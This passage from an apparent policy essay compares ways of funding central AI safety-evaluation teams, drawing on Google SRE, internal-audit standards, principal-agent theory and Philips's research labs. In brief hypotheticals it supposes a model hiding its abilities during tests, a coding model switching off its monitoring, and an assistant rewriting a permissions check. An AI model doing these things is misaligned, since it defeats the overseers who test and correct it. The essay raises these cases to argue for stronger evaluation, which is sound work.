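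Google's site reliability engineers help design and run its services so that they keep working. *How Google SRE and Developers Work Together* (Petoff and Leng, 2021) describes a central organisation of more than 3,000 engineers that gets its posts from product development groups. A development group with 200 posts might keep 188 for its own engineers and transfer 12, since a reliability team typically needs at least six people at each of two sites. The group therefore gives up 12 developers it could have hired in exchange for reliability support. The reliability organisation controls the posts once they have moved.

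Developers who have paid still can't simply hand over a service. According to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, the reliability organisation first considers how important the service is and whether people are available to support it. The two sides agree on staffing, and the engineers review the design, past failures and monitoring. They then negotiate improvements with the developers and train a team before taking over. In one version of the process, this typically took two or three engineers two or three quarters. The organisation is deliberately too small to help every team that asks. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* puts the ratio of reliability engineers to developers below 10 per cent.

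Either side can end the arrangement. *Making the most of an SRE service takeover* (Hilton, 2017) describes a service whose alerts jump from 20 or 30 a week to 100, taking up time that the engineers need for other work. The engineers show the developers the figures and let them choose whether to change the service less often, make its alerts less sensitive, give up support for two other services, or give up support for this one. The reliability team limits the total work, and the developers decide what matters most to them. When a product group's test overruns, a central evaluation team could similarly ask the group which of its other tests it would rather drop.

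Developers sometimes need to move faster than the central specialists want. A Google team that protected products from abuse had to release new defences quickly during attacks, while the reliability engineers asked for more analysis of the effects on the wider system. The company resolved this by training production experts inside the abuse-fighting group and building shared infrastructure that made changes safer. Google reports that new defences then reached users much sooner. This supports the claim that people close to a product know what it urgently needs, although giving them the skills to act on it took several years.

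This funding model has worked for a long time at a large scale, but reliability is easier to fund by request than safety. Developers and reliability engineers agree on a measurable target for each service, and a failure usually shows up quickly and hurts the product of the group that funded the engineers. An AI model that hides its abilities during a test may produce no alert. Google can also let many services run without reliability engineers, because many don't need to be highly reliable. It would be much harder to justify leaving a dangerous model untested because nobody wanted to give up a post.

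These accounts come from Google's own staff and date from 2016 to 2021. Google has since rewritten *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book in which it first described the system, so some details may have changed.

### Product teams may skip tests

One objection is that a product team under pressure will skip tests to save money. This worry is realistic because everyone who received a bill in the computing study looked for ways to cut it, and users in other fields have avoided tests they had to pay for.

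Supporters of charging can reply that the company should make important tests compulsory. A release gate would require the coding assistant to pass a cyber evaluation before launch, and its product team would still pay for it. The team could choose only when to book the evaluators and which optional tests to add. Paying would also encourage the team to prepare, because it would have to pay for another test if the assistant failed.

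Requiring teams to buy certain tests is a good way to cover hazards the company already knows about, but it gives up part of the original argument for letting teams pay. When a team has to buy a test, its purchase no longer shows how much it values the test, so management can't use the price to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere. A manager who can't refuse can also still ask for the cheapest version that satisfies the rule, for instance by capping the computing power, so someone other than the buyer has to set the minimum standard.

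Request funding is best suited to optional tests of known hazards. If two product teams want extra checks on how their assistants handle customer data, and each can judge what the results are worth, charging for the checks is a sensible way to decide who gets the evaluators. The argument is much weaker for risks that no team has asked about, because nobody can judge what a test is worth until someone has explained the hazard.

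### Billing takes time

Negotiating and recording payments takes time away from the work itself. Parker saw this in the agriculture ministry after new government guidance broke large research programmes into many small contracts. The number of scientific staff roughly tripled, but they spent so much time ordering research that they became "commissioning machines" with little time to analyse the results or advise policymakers. This is Parker's own experience rather than a measured comparison, though he saw the system from inside for decades.

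Delays matter even more when a launch date is fixed. If the evaluators and the product manager take five days to agree on scope and price, they use a quarter of the Code of Practice's 20 business days.

The cost of some services is also hard to divide. If three products use the same model, someone has to decide how to split the cost of testing it. A manager at Motorola told the trade magazine CIO that he did without chargeback partly because several departments used the same databases. According to Drury's *The dialectic of IT chargeback systems*, many other organisations never adopted chargeback and relied on different management techniques.

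Companies can reduce the burden of internal billing by billing less often and charging larger units. Ross and colleagues found that firms charging only their largest units received far fewer complaints and no longer had to explain hundred-dollar items to junior managers. One firm estimated each unit's use for the year and billed a twelfth of it every month. Google avoids most individual bills by moving whole staff positions.

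But simpler billing gives product teams less reason to limit their requests. A product group that has already transferred twelve posts pays nothing extra for another request, and a unit on a flat monthly bill has little reason to cancel a test. Requests can then queue up again within each product group, where managers have to decide whose request the engineers will take next.

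## The case for a central budget that product teams do not control

The main objection to request funding is that it turns the central team into a service unit, even if nobody intends this. Product teams have little reason to pay for a test when the harm would fall mostly on others, and they can't order one for a hazard they haven't imagined. They may also prefer not to hear bad news just before a launch. Evaluators whose jobs depend on requests will neglect work that doesn't lead to more of them. The case for a central budget rests mostly on economic theory and the practice of internal auditors. The papers about AI companies describe incentives but rarely measure their effects.

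### When every product team benefits

Suppose five products run on the same model. A test of that model costs 40 and would cut the company's expected loss by 100, spread equally over the five product teams. Each team would gain 20, so none will pay 40, and the company misses a net gain of 60.

The teams could split the bill at 8 each, and each would be 12 better off. But a team that expects the others to go ahead anyway does better by refusing to pay.

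| Teams that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each team that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 12 | |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | −20 | 20 |

The company gains 60 in every row, so the teams disagree only about who pays. Three of them could split the cost and still come out ahead, but each team has a reason to wait, hoping to be one of the two that don't pay.

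The head of the central team could announce that she will run the test only if all five teams pay. Each team would then have to spend 8 to gain 20, so it would be worth paying if the team believed she would cancel a valuable test over one refusal. A team could still claim to gain only 5 and demand a discount. If charges depend on how much each team benefits, even teams that exaggerate their needs when evaluations are free have a reason to understate them.

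Headquarters can avoid these negotiations because it receives the whole benefit. It spends 40 from the central budget and saves 100, without needing to know each product's share of the savings. For hazards in a shared model, this is a strong argument for central funding, and it holds even if every product manager is honest and competent.

### When outsiders bear the harm

Now suppose that a test costs 150, saves the company 100 and saves people outside it 200. Society would gain 150, but the company would lose 50, so headquarters declines it too. When headquarters controls the budget instead of product teams, it considers losses to the company's other products, but not losses to outsiders. Some of the worst hazards fall mainly on outsiders. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may suffer far more than the developer does.

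Headquarters would buy the test if it expected to bear more than 50 of the outsiders' 200, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Compulsory insurance is one way to bring this about. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would enforce minimum safety measures against catastrophic risks. Governments can also do some of the testing themselves. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), British and American government institutes have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

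Headquarters may also turn down tests that would be good for the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that managers will put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. It adds that many AI developers are startups with enormous losses, and that their owners and managers probably worry about survival as well as market share. OpenAI says in its charter that it is concerned about a race late in AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes. A chief executive who has to raise money may feel this pressure more strongly than a product manager.

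The board can set the budget instead of the chief executive doing so. Board members don't run the launch, and they are responsible for the whole company. But they also want the company to survive, so this only partly answers the objection. A central budget protects evaluators from product teams much better than it protects them from the pressure of competition between companies.

### Tests nobody thinks to order

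Under request funding, an evaluator who suspects that a coding model would switch off its monitoring has to persuade a product manager to fund a test. He would reasonably ask for evidence, but she needs to run the test to get it. With a central budget, she could spend three days on a small trial and then decide whether the larger test was worth six weeks.

New abilities make this problem worse because dangerous ones can appear unpredictably during development and remain undetected until long after launch (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). Evaluators can't test for everything, and a product manager choosing what to test is unlikely to look for abilities unrelated to the product.

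Central teams have blind spots too. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper arguing for compulsory outside oversight, observes that red teams inside companies are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine. They may not anticipate how a chatbot could harm a child or a confused elderly person. The people directing Anthropic's security effort in spring 2026, for example, overlooked evaluations by third parties. A central budget lets a team investigate a suspected problem without finding someone else to fund the work, but someone still has to suspect the problem first.

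### Bad news before a launch

Suppose a fault would cost the company 100, of which the product team would bear 20. Fixing it would delay the launch and cost the team 30. The team will launch whether or not it knows about the fault, because the fix would cost it more than the fault would. A test is therefore worth nothing to the team's manager, and may even hurt him if it leaves a record that he knew about the fault. The company, however, would spend 30 to avoid a loss of 100.

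*The Watchtower Imperative* similarly claims that AI companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Neither paper establishes how common these problems are. A team with its own budget can still face this pressure, since a manager who can't cancel a test can complain about its scope or ask for the results sooner.

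If a fault will embarrass a product in its first week, the product's manager would rather hear about it from an evaluator than from a customer. Schuett points out that Alphabet's shares fell by 9 per cent, or about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But a product team has the least reason to pay for tests when harm takes a long time to appear, is hard to trace or falls on somebody else.

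### What happens to work that is hard to measure

Economists have a formal model of why evaluators might neglect risks that no one asked them to examine. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

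The model also applies to an evaluator, who chooses between running requested tests, which her employer can count, and looking for risks no one asked her to check, which is much harder to measure.

1. She spends *t*₁ hours on requested tests and *t*₂ hours looking for new hazards. The company receives a benefit *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the work has a personal cost to her of *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). Only the total number of hours matters to her, since she finds both tasks equally tiring.
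2. She enjoys her job up to a point, say 40 hours a week, and will work that much for a fixed salary. Within those hours she doesn't mind which task she does. The head of her team can therefore ask her to spend 28 hours on requests and 12 on new hazards.
3. The company can't observe her effort directly. It sees *x*, a noisy count of the requested tests she completes, and has no measure of the other task. It pays her *β* + *αx*, where *β* is her salary and *α* is a bonus for each unit of measured output.
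4. If the bonus is positive, another hour on requests earns her money and another hour on new hazards doesn't. She moves all 12 hours to requests. She might also work 45 hours instead of 40, so the company gets more work in total, but nobody is looking for new hazards.
5. If the bonus is negative, so that she loses money for every request she completes, she stops doing them. The company can get both kinds of work only by setting the bonus at zero and paying a fixed salary.

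Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when a worker has two useful tasks, only one of which is measured, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income, because a bonus for the measured task diverts her attention from the other.

The result depends on strong assumptions. A company whose evaluators never look for new hazards still gets something from the requested tests, and an hour on one task may not be a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. A more general version of the model gives the best bonus for the measured task when the employer can't measure the other task but the worker does some of it anyway:

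*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ is the value to the company of slightly more requested testing, and *B*₂ is the value of slightly more work on new hazards. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much doing one task makes the other more tiring. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and *σ*² is the amount of noise in the measure. More noise means a smaller bonus, because the worker wants compensation for a less predictable income.

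The numerator matters more for evaluation teams. Suppose the measure has no noise, another hour of requested work is worth 10, another hour looking for new hazards is worth 12, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5. The best bonus is then 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4, while an employer who ignored the second task would offer 10. If looking for hazards becomes more valuable, the bonus should fall further.

The sign changes if the tasks help each other. An evaluator running a requested test on the coding assistant might notice something alarming in the logs that makes her other work easier. If *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ were −0.5, the best bonus would be 16, more than the requested work alone is worth. So request funding isn't always bad for unrequested work. The danger is greatest when evaluators are short of time and requested tests teach them little about new hazards.

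Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is about how employers pay workers. Applying it to a department means treating the head of the central team as the worker and next year's budget as her bonus. If each week of billed tests helps her keep her staff and a week spent on new hazards doesn't, she has a reason to assign everyone to billed tests, even though their salaries are fixed. Extending the model this way is plausible, but Holmstrom and Milgrom didn't study evaluation teams or internal billing.

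The real-world examples come from other businesses. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit bonus, while franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales. Both patterns fit the theory, though the fast-food comparison could have other explanations.

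The model also suggests two ways to keep some rewards for requested work. A company can limit the competing task, for instance by capping the number of requests a team may accept, or it can assign the two kinds of work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer can divide tasks freely between two otherwise identical workers who put in different amounts of work, the best arrangement gives the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives without causing the other tasks to be neglected. A company could similarly pay one group of evaluators per request and give another a fixed budget.

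Having different people run tests and look for new hazards can't solve every problem, because whoever runs a test still has to balance speed and care. An evaluator who earns more for each completed test can still run shallow ones.

### How internal auditors protect their budgets

Internal auditors have faced a version of this problem for decades. They check whether a company's risk management and controls work, so they regularly criticise people who would rather not fund those checks. The norm in their profession is for the board to approve their budget.

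The current rules are the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA's *New IPPF and global internal audit standards*. Under these standards, the board should approve the auditors' plan, budget and staffing, ask whether any limit on their scope, access, authority or resources prevents them from doing their job, and meet the head of internal audit without senior managers present.

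The standards also treat adequate funding as part of independence. A budget cut that leaves auditors unable to fulfil their responsibilities may impair their independence, just as pressure to change a finding would. The head of internal audit must tell the board about any impairment and confirm the function's independence at least once a year. The head must also assess whether the function has enough resources and explain the effects of any shortfall to the board. A central evaluation team could do the same by listing the tests it would have to drop if it lost a quarter of its computing power.

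Besides approving the internal audit budget, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, and should secure unrestricted access to the records, people and property that the auditors need. An AI evaluation team would need similar access to models and their training data.

The standards don't guarantee internal audit a generous budget, but they make it harder for the board to underfund it without anybody noticing. If the board or management refuses one of the conditions, the head of internal audit has to explain, with examples, how this might affect the work. They may agree on an alternative, which she must document. If she still disagrees, she can conclude that the function doesn't meet the standards, and should document the refusal and make that record available to an outside assessor. Outside assessments must take place at least every five years.

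### Would this work at an AI developer?

Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced models need their own internal audit functions. Part-time board members depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. When a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, an internal auditor can tell the board whether to trust the method behind the estimate.

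He gives several reasons why that method may be unreliable. Developers may not test for some abilities, and laboratory tests may not predict how a model behaves outside the laboratory. The people who build a model often run the tests during training, and may play down worrying results, consciously or not. Most tests also show what a model does but not why, so a model could mislead its testers. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, sit in when staff discuss the results and check whether the company follows its safety rules. They could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers.

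Schuett cites the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 as an example of what can happen when directors distrust the information they receive. Board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome, since many of the facts weren't public.

An internal audit function would not replace a central evaluation team. In the risk management model that Schuett uses, the people who provide a product are the first line and remain responsible for its risks. The second line supports, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two for the board. A central team that tests models and builds safeguards belongs mostly to the second line, so it shouldn't audit its own work. The rules on funding auditors are therefore a useful precedent for evaluators,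 but don't directly apply to them.

Few developers had promised anything like this by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve companies' safety frameworks and gave seven 0 per cent for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, for committing to independent internal audit, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 per cent for vaguer commitments to independent review. These scores measure commitments, so a developer could have internal auditors and still score badly.

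Even a company that wants internal auditors may have difficulty finding qualified ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that experts broadly support internal auditing at AI companies, but that few people have expertise in both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent.

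### Irrelevant work, slow plans and closed doors

A guaranteed budget can protect work that nobody needs. Evaluators might spend a year refining a test for an unlikely hazard while product teams wait for basic help, and some corporate research laboratories lost touch with their companies' needs in this way. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, too, a fixed salary works only if the worker is willing to follow the employer's priorities, and an evaluator with a favourite project may not be.

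The auditors' standards address this problem through supervision. The board approves the audit plan and sets performance objectives at least once a year, and outside assessors review the work. A board could ask the head of a central evaluation team which new hazards she considered, why she chose some and rejected others, and how long it took to begin testing each one she chose. It would not need to ask whether a product manager was willing to pay for the tests. But the board would have to understand the answers, which is difficult for part-time directors who know little about how models work.

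Board approval can also be slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, while audit plans typically cover the next twelve months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyber-attacks in which people using its model still closely directed the work. Three months later, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A central team tied to a plan set in January could miss such a change as easily as a team that waits for requests.

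Gomez and colleagues recommend keeping capacity for unscheduled reviews, which can provide limited assurance within six to eight weeks. For an evaluation team, this means the board should approve some staff time and computing power without deciding in advance how to use them. Central funding improves responsiveness to risk only if the team can spend some of it before the next planning meeting.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may stop talking openly to evaluators who look like inspectors. Schuett expects some researchers and executives to find auditors annoying, and to resist them if they fear that an audit will expose flaws in their work. He adds that the existing divide between product and safety teams at some developers would make cooperation harder. Ahlawat and colleagues' findings about embedded ethics staff support this concern.

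Outside reviewers can have even less access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to questions about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. The public may find an outside firm more credible because it is independent, but the firm can't check very much until the company trusts it with secrets.

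A formal right of access helps when evaluators know which record to ask for, but it is less useful for finding out that a product team changed its plans in an informal conversation. Evaluators who are paid centrally but temporarily assigned to the product team are more likely to hear about such changes.

But if they help design a safeguard during the loan, they shouldn't judge it. In a similar case, when a head of internal audit temporarily takes on another job in the company, the auditors' standards require an independent third party to provide assurance for that area during the assignment and for the next twelve months.

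## The case for a mixed budget, and the experience of corporate research laboratories

Evaluators who depend on requests from product teams know what is about to launch, but have little money to investigate anything else. A guaranteed central budget lets them choose what to investigate, but they may hear about launches late. A mixed budget is meant to avoid both problems, with requests keeping the central team in regular contact with products and a reserved share paying for work on risks that no product team has asked about. AI developers don't disclose how they divide their evaluation budgets, so the best evidence comes from corporate research laboratories, some of which have moved between central and divisional funding.

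### Why combine them

Evaluators can find new problems while doing requested work. For example, an evaluator checking how a coding assistant handles customer data might see in the logs that the assistant had rewritten a permissions check. If her team were funded only through requests, she would need a sponsor to look closer. If it were funded only centrally, she might never have read those logs. With a mixed budget, she can finish the requested work and start on the new problem the following week.

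Taking requests may also protect the team politically. When management looks for savings, product managers have more reason to defend a team that gives them useful tests than one known mainly for unwelcome findings.

But a badly designed mix could combine the faults of its parts. The company would still have to negotiate and bill for requests, and the reserve might be too small for a serious investigation, or the company might spend it elsewhere whenever a launch was late. Whether the mix works depends on a few rules that are easy to overlook.

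### Designing the reserved share

A percentage is a poor guide to whether the reserve is big enough. The test of whether a coding model would switch off its monitoring needed 12 evaluator-weeks. A team of ten has about 130 evaluator-weeks in a quarter, so a 10 per cent reserve would cover one such test and a 30 per cent reserve would cover three. A team of three has only 39 evaluator-weeks, so even a 30 per cent reserve would fall just short of one test. It makes more sense to decide how many new hazards the team should be able to investigate each quarter, and then calculate the percentage.

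The company also has to decide whether to set the reserve as a fixed amount or as a percentage of the total budget. If product teams pay for 70 units of work and the reserve is 30, both methods give the same result. If product teams then cut their orders to 40, a reserve of 30 per cent of the total falls to about 17, while a fixed reserve stays at 30. A percentage therefore has the same weakness as Rothschild's surcharge, because it shrinks when customers order less.

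The head of the central team should probably be able to spend the reserve without asking anyone. If a committee that includes product managers has to approve each project, those managers regain the power to block it. The board can review the team's choices afterwards. It can also check that product teams aren't using the reserve for their own work, because a manager who has run out of money has a reason to describe a routine test as an investigation of a new hazard.

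Computing power needs its own reserve and is harder to spread over time than staff. Suppose the team has 30 units of computing power a week and wants to run a test that needs 90 before a launch on Friday. If it can use only its weekly allowance, the test takes three weeks. If it can save unused allowance or draw on future weeks, it can finish in time, but somebody else has to give up 60 units that week. The company should decide in advance whose work will be delayed. OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge was for a reserved share, but a percentage alone doesn't determine who gets priority when chips are scarce.

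### When a launch borrows from the reserve

The hardest rule to get right is whether urgent requests may use the reserve. Suppose a central team has 100 units of staff time a quarter, with 30 reserved for work it chooses itself and 70 for requests. A launch brings requests for 90 units. If product teams can use the reserve for the other 20, only 10 units remain for the central team's own work. If they can't, 20 units of requests have to wait, which may delay the launch.

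Borrowing from the central team once does limited damage, but Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model launch every 110 days, which is close to once a quarter. If every launch takes 20 units that are never returned, the central team has 40 units a year for its own work instead of 120. The company's nominal 30 per cent reserve is then effectively 10 per cent.

Making product teams repay what they borrow doesn't help if there is a launch every quarter. In the second quarter they return 20 units, which raises the reserve to 50 and leaves 50 for requests. The next launch again brings requests for 90, so they borrow 40, which leaves the central team with 10 again. The debt grows by 20 units every quarter, so after four launches product teams owe 80, more than the 70 they receive in a quarter. Management will probably write the debt off.

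Repayment works if there are quiet periods. The table compares a launch every quarter with a launch every other quarter, assuming product teams request only 50 units in the quarters between launches.

| Rule | Own work in a year, launch every quarter | Own work in a year, launch every other quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 120 units, with a backlog of 80 units of requests | 120 units, with some requests a quarter late |
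| Borrowing without repayment | 40 units | 80 units |
| Borrowing, repaid the next quarter | 40 units, with 80 still owed | 120 units, with nothing owed |

When there is a launch every quarter, the company wants 90 units of requested work and 30 units of the team's own work from a team that can do 100. Under any borrowing rule, 20 units will go undone, and the rule only determines which ones. Product managers complain when their requests go unmet, and the head of the central team can use the backlog to argue for more staff, but there may be nobody to complain when unrequested work goes undone. That is a good reason to forbid borrowing by default, even though doing so will sometimes delay a launch.

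Borrowing also does more harm than the figures show, because they are calculated as if staff-units were interchangeable. If an evaluator leaves a six-week investigation in the fourth week to help with a launch, developers may change the model before she returns, and she would then have to start again. And a product manager who expects to be able to borrow evaluators has less reason to book tests early.

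An outright ban would be too rigid, since a launch might depend on urgently checking a fix for a serious fault. An executive who isn't responsible for the product could approve exceptions and record which investigation each one delays. The central team should also be able to take staff from requested work when it finds something alarming. Anthropic did something similar on a much larger scale when it moved product engineers to security in spring 2026.

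### Philips before contract research

Philips, the Dutch electronics company, moved its research laboratories from central to mixed funding in 1989. Under the old system, the company's board set the research budget, about 1.1 per cent of sales in the late 1970s, and collected it from the product divisions as a percentage of their turnover, according to Europhysics News (1979). The laboratories chose their own programmes. This was still a central budget because the divisions couldn't withhold the money, even when they made no profit.

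Managers worried about the distance between research and products long before the funding changed. *80 Years of Research at the Philips Natuurkundig Laboratorium* (De Vries, 2005) describes a 1974 talk by Pannenborg, the board member responsible for research. He expected the effectiveness of research to rise and then fall, in a bell-shaped curve, as its connection with product development became stronger. Too weak a connection would leave researchers in an ivory tower, while too strong a connection would make research indistinguishable from development, with no reason to exist. The "Pannenborg curve" is an argument for a mixed budget, but he based it on judgement rather than measurements.

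Critics said the researchers didn't know enough about the market and often couldn't estimate what a new product would cost. The researchers complained that the components division disliked ideas from outside and had too few qualified people to develop them. According to De Vries, both sides felt the gap between them was too hard to bridge. This supports the claim that centrally funded researchers can lose touch with products, although the divisions seem to have been partly responsible.

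Philips tried to bring research and the product divisions closer together without changing who paid for research. By 1979 it had 34 committees in which research managers met managers from the divisions. In the 1980s, the minutes of the research managers' meetings contained noticeably fewer complaints about the divisions. De Vries warns against drawing firm conclusions from this, but any improvement in relations came while research was still funded entirely from the central budget.

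The laboratories also became less willing to do research that no division wanted. In 1982 they stopped working on magnetic bubbles, a possible way to store computer data, because its prospects were doubtful and no division would invest in it. That may have been the right decision, since Bell Labs had also given up on them. They later abandoned superconductivity because the divisions weren't interested. In 1986 P. Kramer, who chaired the research managers' meetings, said that Philips was producing few real breakthroughs compared with the 1950s and 1960s, and blamed researchers' reluctance to pursue subjects without an obvious application. So the laboratories were already behaving somewhat like a service unit several years before they had to sell their research.

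Even when a division requested research, it didn't always know what it wanted. In the 1980s the components division commissioned the main laboratory, known as the Nat.Lab., to develop a one-megabit memory chip in a joint project with Siemens. The division's top managers didn't want the project, although the board and other managers in the division supported it. The division set no clear production targets and didn't define what the chip was for. The project ended abruptly in 1989, and many people lost their jobs. An evaluation team could have the same problem if one manager orders a test and nobody in the product team has decided what to do with the result.

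### Philips after contract research

From 1989 Philips's research organisation had to earn about two-thirds of its budget through contracts with product divisions. The board kept paying for the remaining third to protect risky, long-term research. This was a larger share than research managers had suggested a year earlier, when they said exploratory work should ideally make up 20 per cent of the total.

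The board made the change to force researchers to concentrate on the divisions' immediate needs. But in February 1988 every division except lighting had already said it wanted to pay less for research. The domestic appliances division thought it shouldn't have to contribute to exploratory research at all, much as the business units in Ross and colleagues' computing study objected to the markup. Philips then sold its defence division, so the laboratories lost a customer. Managers recognised that divisions were cutting research when profits were poor, which was when new products might have helped them most.

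Some people in the divisions were pleased with the new arrangement. Research directors negotiated the contracts with each division's chief technology officer, and several of these officers had come from the Nat.Lab. One who worked on audio products told De Vries that contracts had improved an already close relationship. Another, in semiconductors, also described good relations. But these men already knew the researchers well, so the good relations may have come more from personal contacts than from the contracts. Most of the 1990 programme continued existing research, so contracts didn't immediately give the divisions very different projects.

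The losses are also hard to measure. Some division managers worried that long-term research would suffer, even though they were the customers. Materials research was hard to sell because it often didn't belong to a specific product. Philips tried to keep some important skills alive by letting researchers develop and sell products themselves. The first of these ventures made lasers for optical communication and was profitable, with annual sales reaching about 60 million guilders. About 200 people worked in such ventures in 1991.

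At the same time, Philips was cutting jobs throughout the company. Philips Nat.Lab.'s *Directiemededeling nr. 496* (1990), a notice to staff, announced that the restructuring of the components division would eliminate about 220 jobs at the laboratory. The following January, according to Philips Nat.Lab.'s *Kernpunten uit Directiemededelingen d.d. 15 jan. 1991* (1991), the laboratory's managers announced 120 cuts on top of 270 from September 1990. They blamed the company's very poor finances and said they would end some activities that weren't directly relevant to the research output others had requested.

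A centrally funded laboratory could also have shrunk in a crisis, so contract research didn't necessarily cause these cuts. But the work that people had requested was safer from cuts, even though the board had reserved a third of the research budget for other things. An AI company that creates a reserve should therefore decide in advance what happens to it in a bad year. If the reserve falls in proportion to the rest of the budget, evaluators and product teams share the loss, but it will shrink faster if management protects requested work first.

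Europhysics News (1993) put research spending at about 1 per cent of the company's sales, only slightly lower than in the 1970s. The five laboratories had a staff of 2,900, and two-thirds of the research money came from contracts with the five remaining divisions.

Van Gerven (2023) reports in *Let's not mourn the demise of the Natlab* that many veterans of Philips's Nat.Lab. date its decline to 1989, because contracts made researchers dependent on the divisions. He argues that the laboratory couldn't have survived in any scenario. A financial crisis, large job cuts and a new funding model all arrived within about two years, so there is no good way to tell how much damage the contracts did. The Philips case is better evidence of the pressures on a mixed budget than of its overall effect.

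Dickinson reports in *GE's Walter Robb* that Robb, General Electric's head of corporate research, controlled 10 per cent of a $1.2 billion research and development budget and directed 2,000 people who worked for the whole company. This does not mean that GE protected less research than Philips, because Robb's tenth was a share of all the company's research and development, while the Philips board's third was a share of the research budget alone. An AI company could similarly announce that it reserves a large share of its evaluation budget, yet protect little work because that budget is tiny.

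### What patents reveal about central funding

Economists have compared centralised and decentralised research across many firms, mostly by studying their patents. The best-known study is Argyres and Silverman's *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge* (2004). They predicted that centralised research would lead to inventions with a larger and broader influence on later technology because it makes coordination between business units easier. A battery chemist who has to negotiate with two other divisions to borrow their engineers may settle for an invention that only her own division needs. They also expected researchers with central funding to search more widely for ideas.

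Argyres and Silverman measured centralisation by whether headquarters or the business units controlled the research budget, and an invention's influence by the later patents that cited it. Firms with centralised research produced inventions with a larger and broader influence. However, the study compared different firms, so it couldn't show what happens when a firm changes how it funds research.

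Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) studied such changes in a follow-up, *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*. They used surveys from 1991 to 2000 in which large American companies reported how much of their research and development budget came from headquarters and how much from business units. They kept 96 firms that had answered in several years, and added other firms with many patents to separate the effects of a funding change from wider industry trends, for a total of 670 firms over 20 years. They checked public sources for a random sample of the added firms, found no funding changes, and assumed that the rest hadn't changed their funding either.

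They measured the breadth of a patent's influence by the technical classes of the later patents that cited it:

breadth = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Each *s* is the share of citations from one class. The score is 0 if every citation comes from the same class, and 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8 if the citations are spread evenly over five classes. The researchers also applied the formula to the patents each invention cited, to see how widely its inventors had searched for ideas.

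Moving from entirely divisional to entirely central funding was associated with a rise of about 18 per cent in breadth of influence and 8.5 per cent in breadth of search, although the second result was statistically weaker. Few companies would make such a drastic change. If the relationship is proportional, moving 30 per cent of the budget to headquarters would be associated with a modest rise of about 5 per cent in breadth of influence. Argyres and colleagues found similar patterns when they excluded firms that had made dramatic changes, which is encouraging for companies considering a mixed budget.

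After a firm centralised its budget, more of its inventors began working with colleagues outside their usual groups, a change that became statistically clear after about three years. The firm's patents broadened at a similar pace, and their breadth levelled off after five or six years. The new working relationships accounted for only 13 to 18 per cent of the link between central funding and broader patents, so most of it must have another explanation. Researchers may choose broader projects when headquarters funds them.

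Decentralising the budget had no clear effect on patents or working relationships, but only nine firms made large moves in that direction, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Argyres and colleagues suggest that old relationships may survive for years after a firm decentralises its budget. If so, evaluators whose central budget was cut might still hear about problems at first from people they had worked with before, and managers could wrongly conclude that the budget hadn't mattered.

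*The Organization of R&D in American Corporations* (Arora, Belenzon and Rios, 2011), a study of 1,290 listed American companies and almost 600,000 patents, gives a broadly similar picture. It describes the choice of structure as a trade-off between responding to a business's immediate local needs and doing research that benefits the whole firm. In a later version of the work, summarised by Argyres and colleagues, firms with centralised research tended to invest more in research and development, publish more scientific papers and obtain more patents per dollar spent.

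None of these studies shows that centrally funded laboratories lost touch with products. How widely a patent influences other technologies does not show how valuable it is to the company that owns it. The patent results support only one half of the case for a mixed budget, that central money pays for broader work. The Philips record is more relevant to the other half, that requests keep specialists close to products, but it is also more ambiguous.

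### Firms choose their own structure

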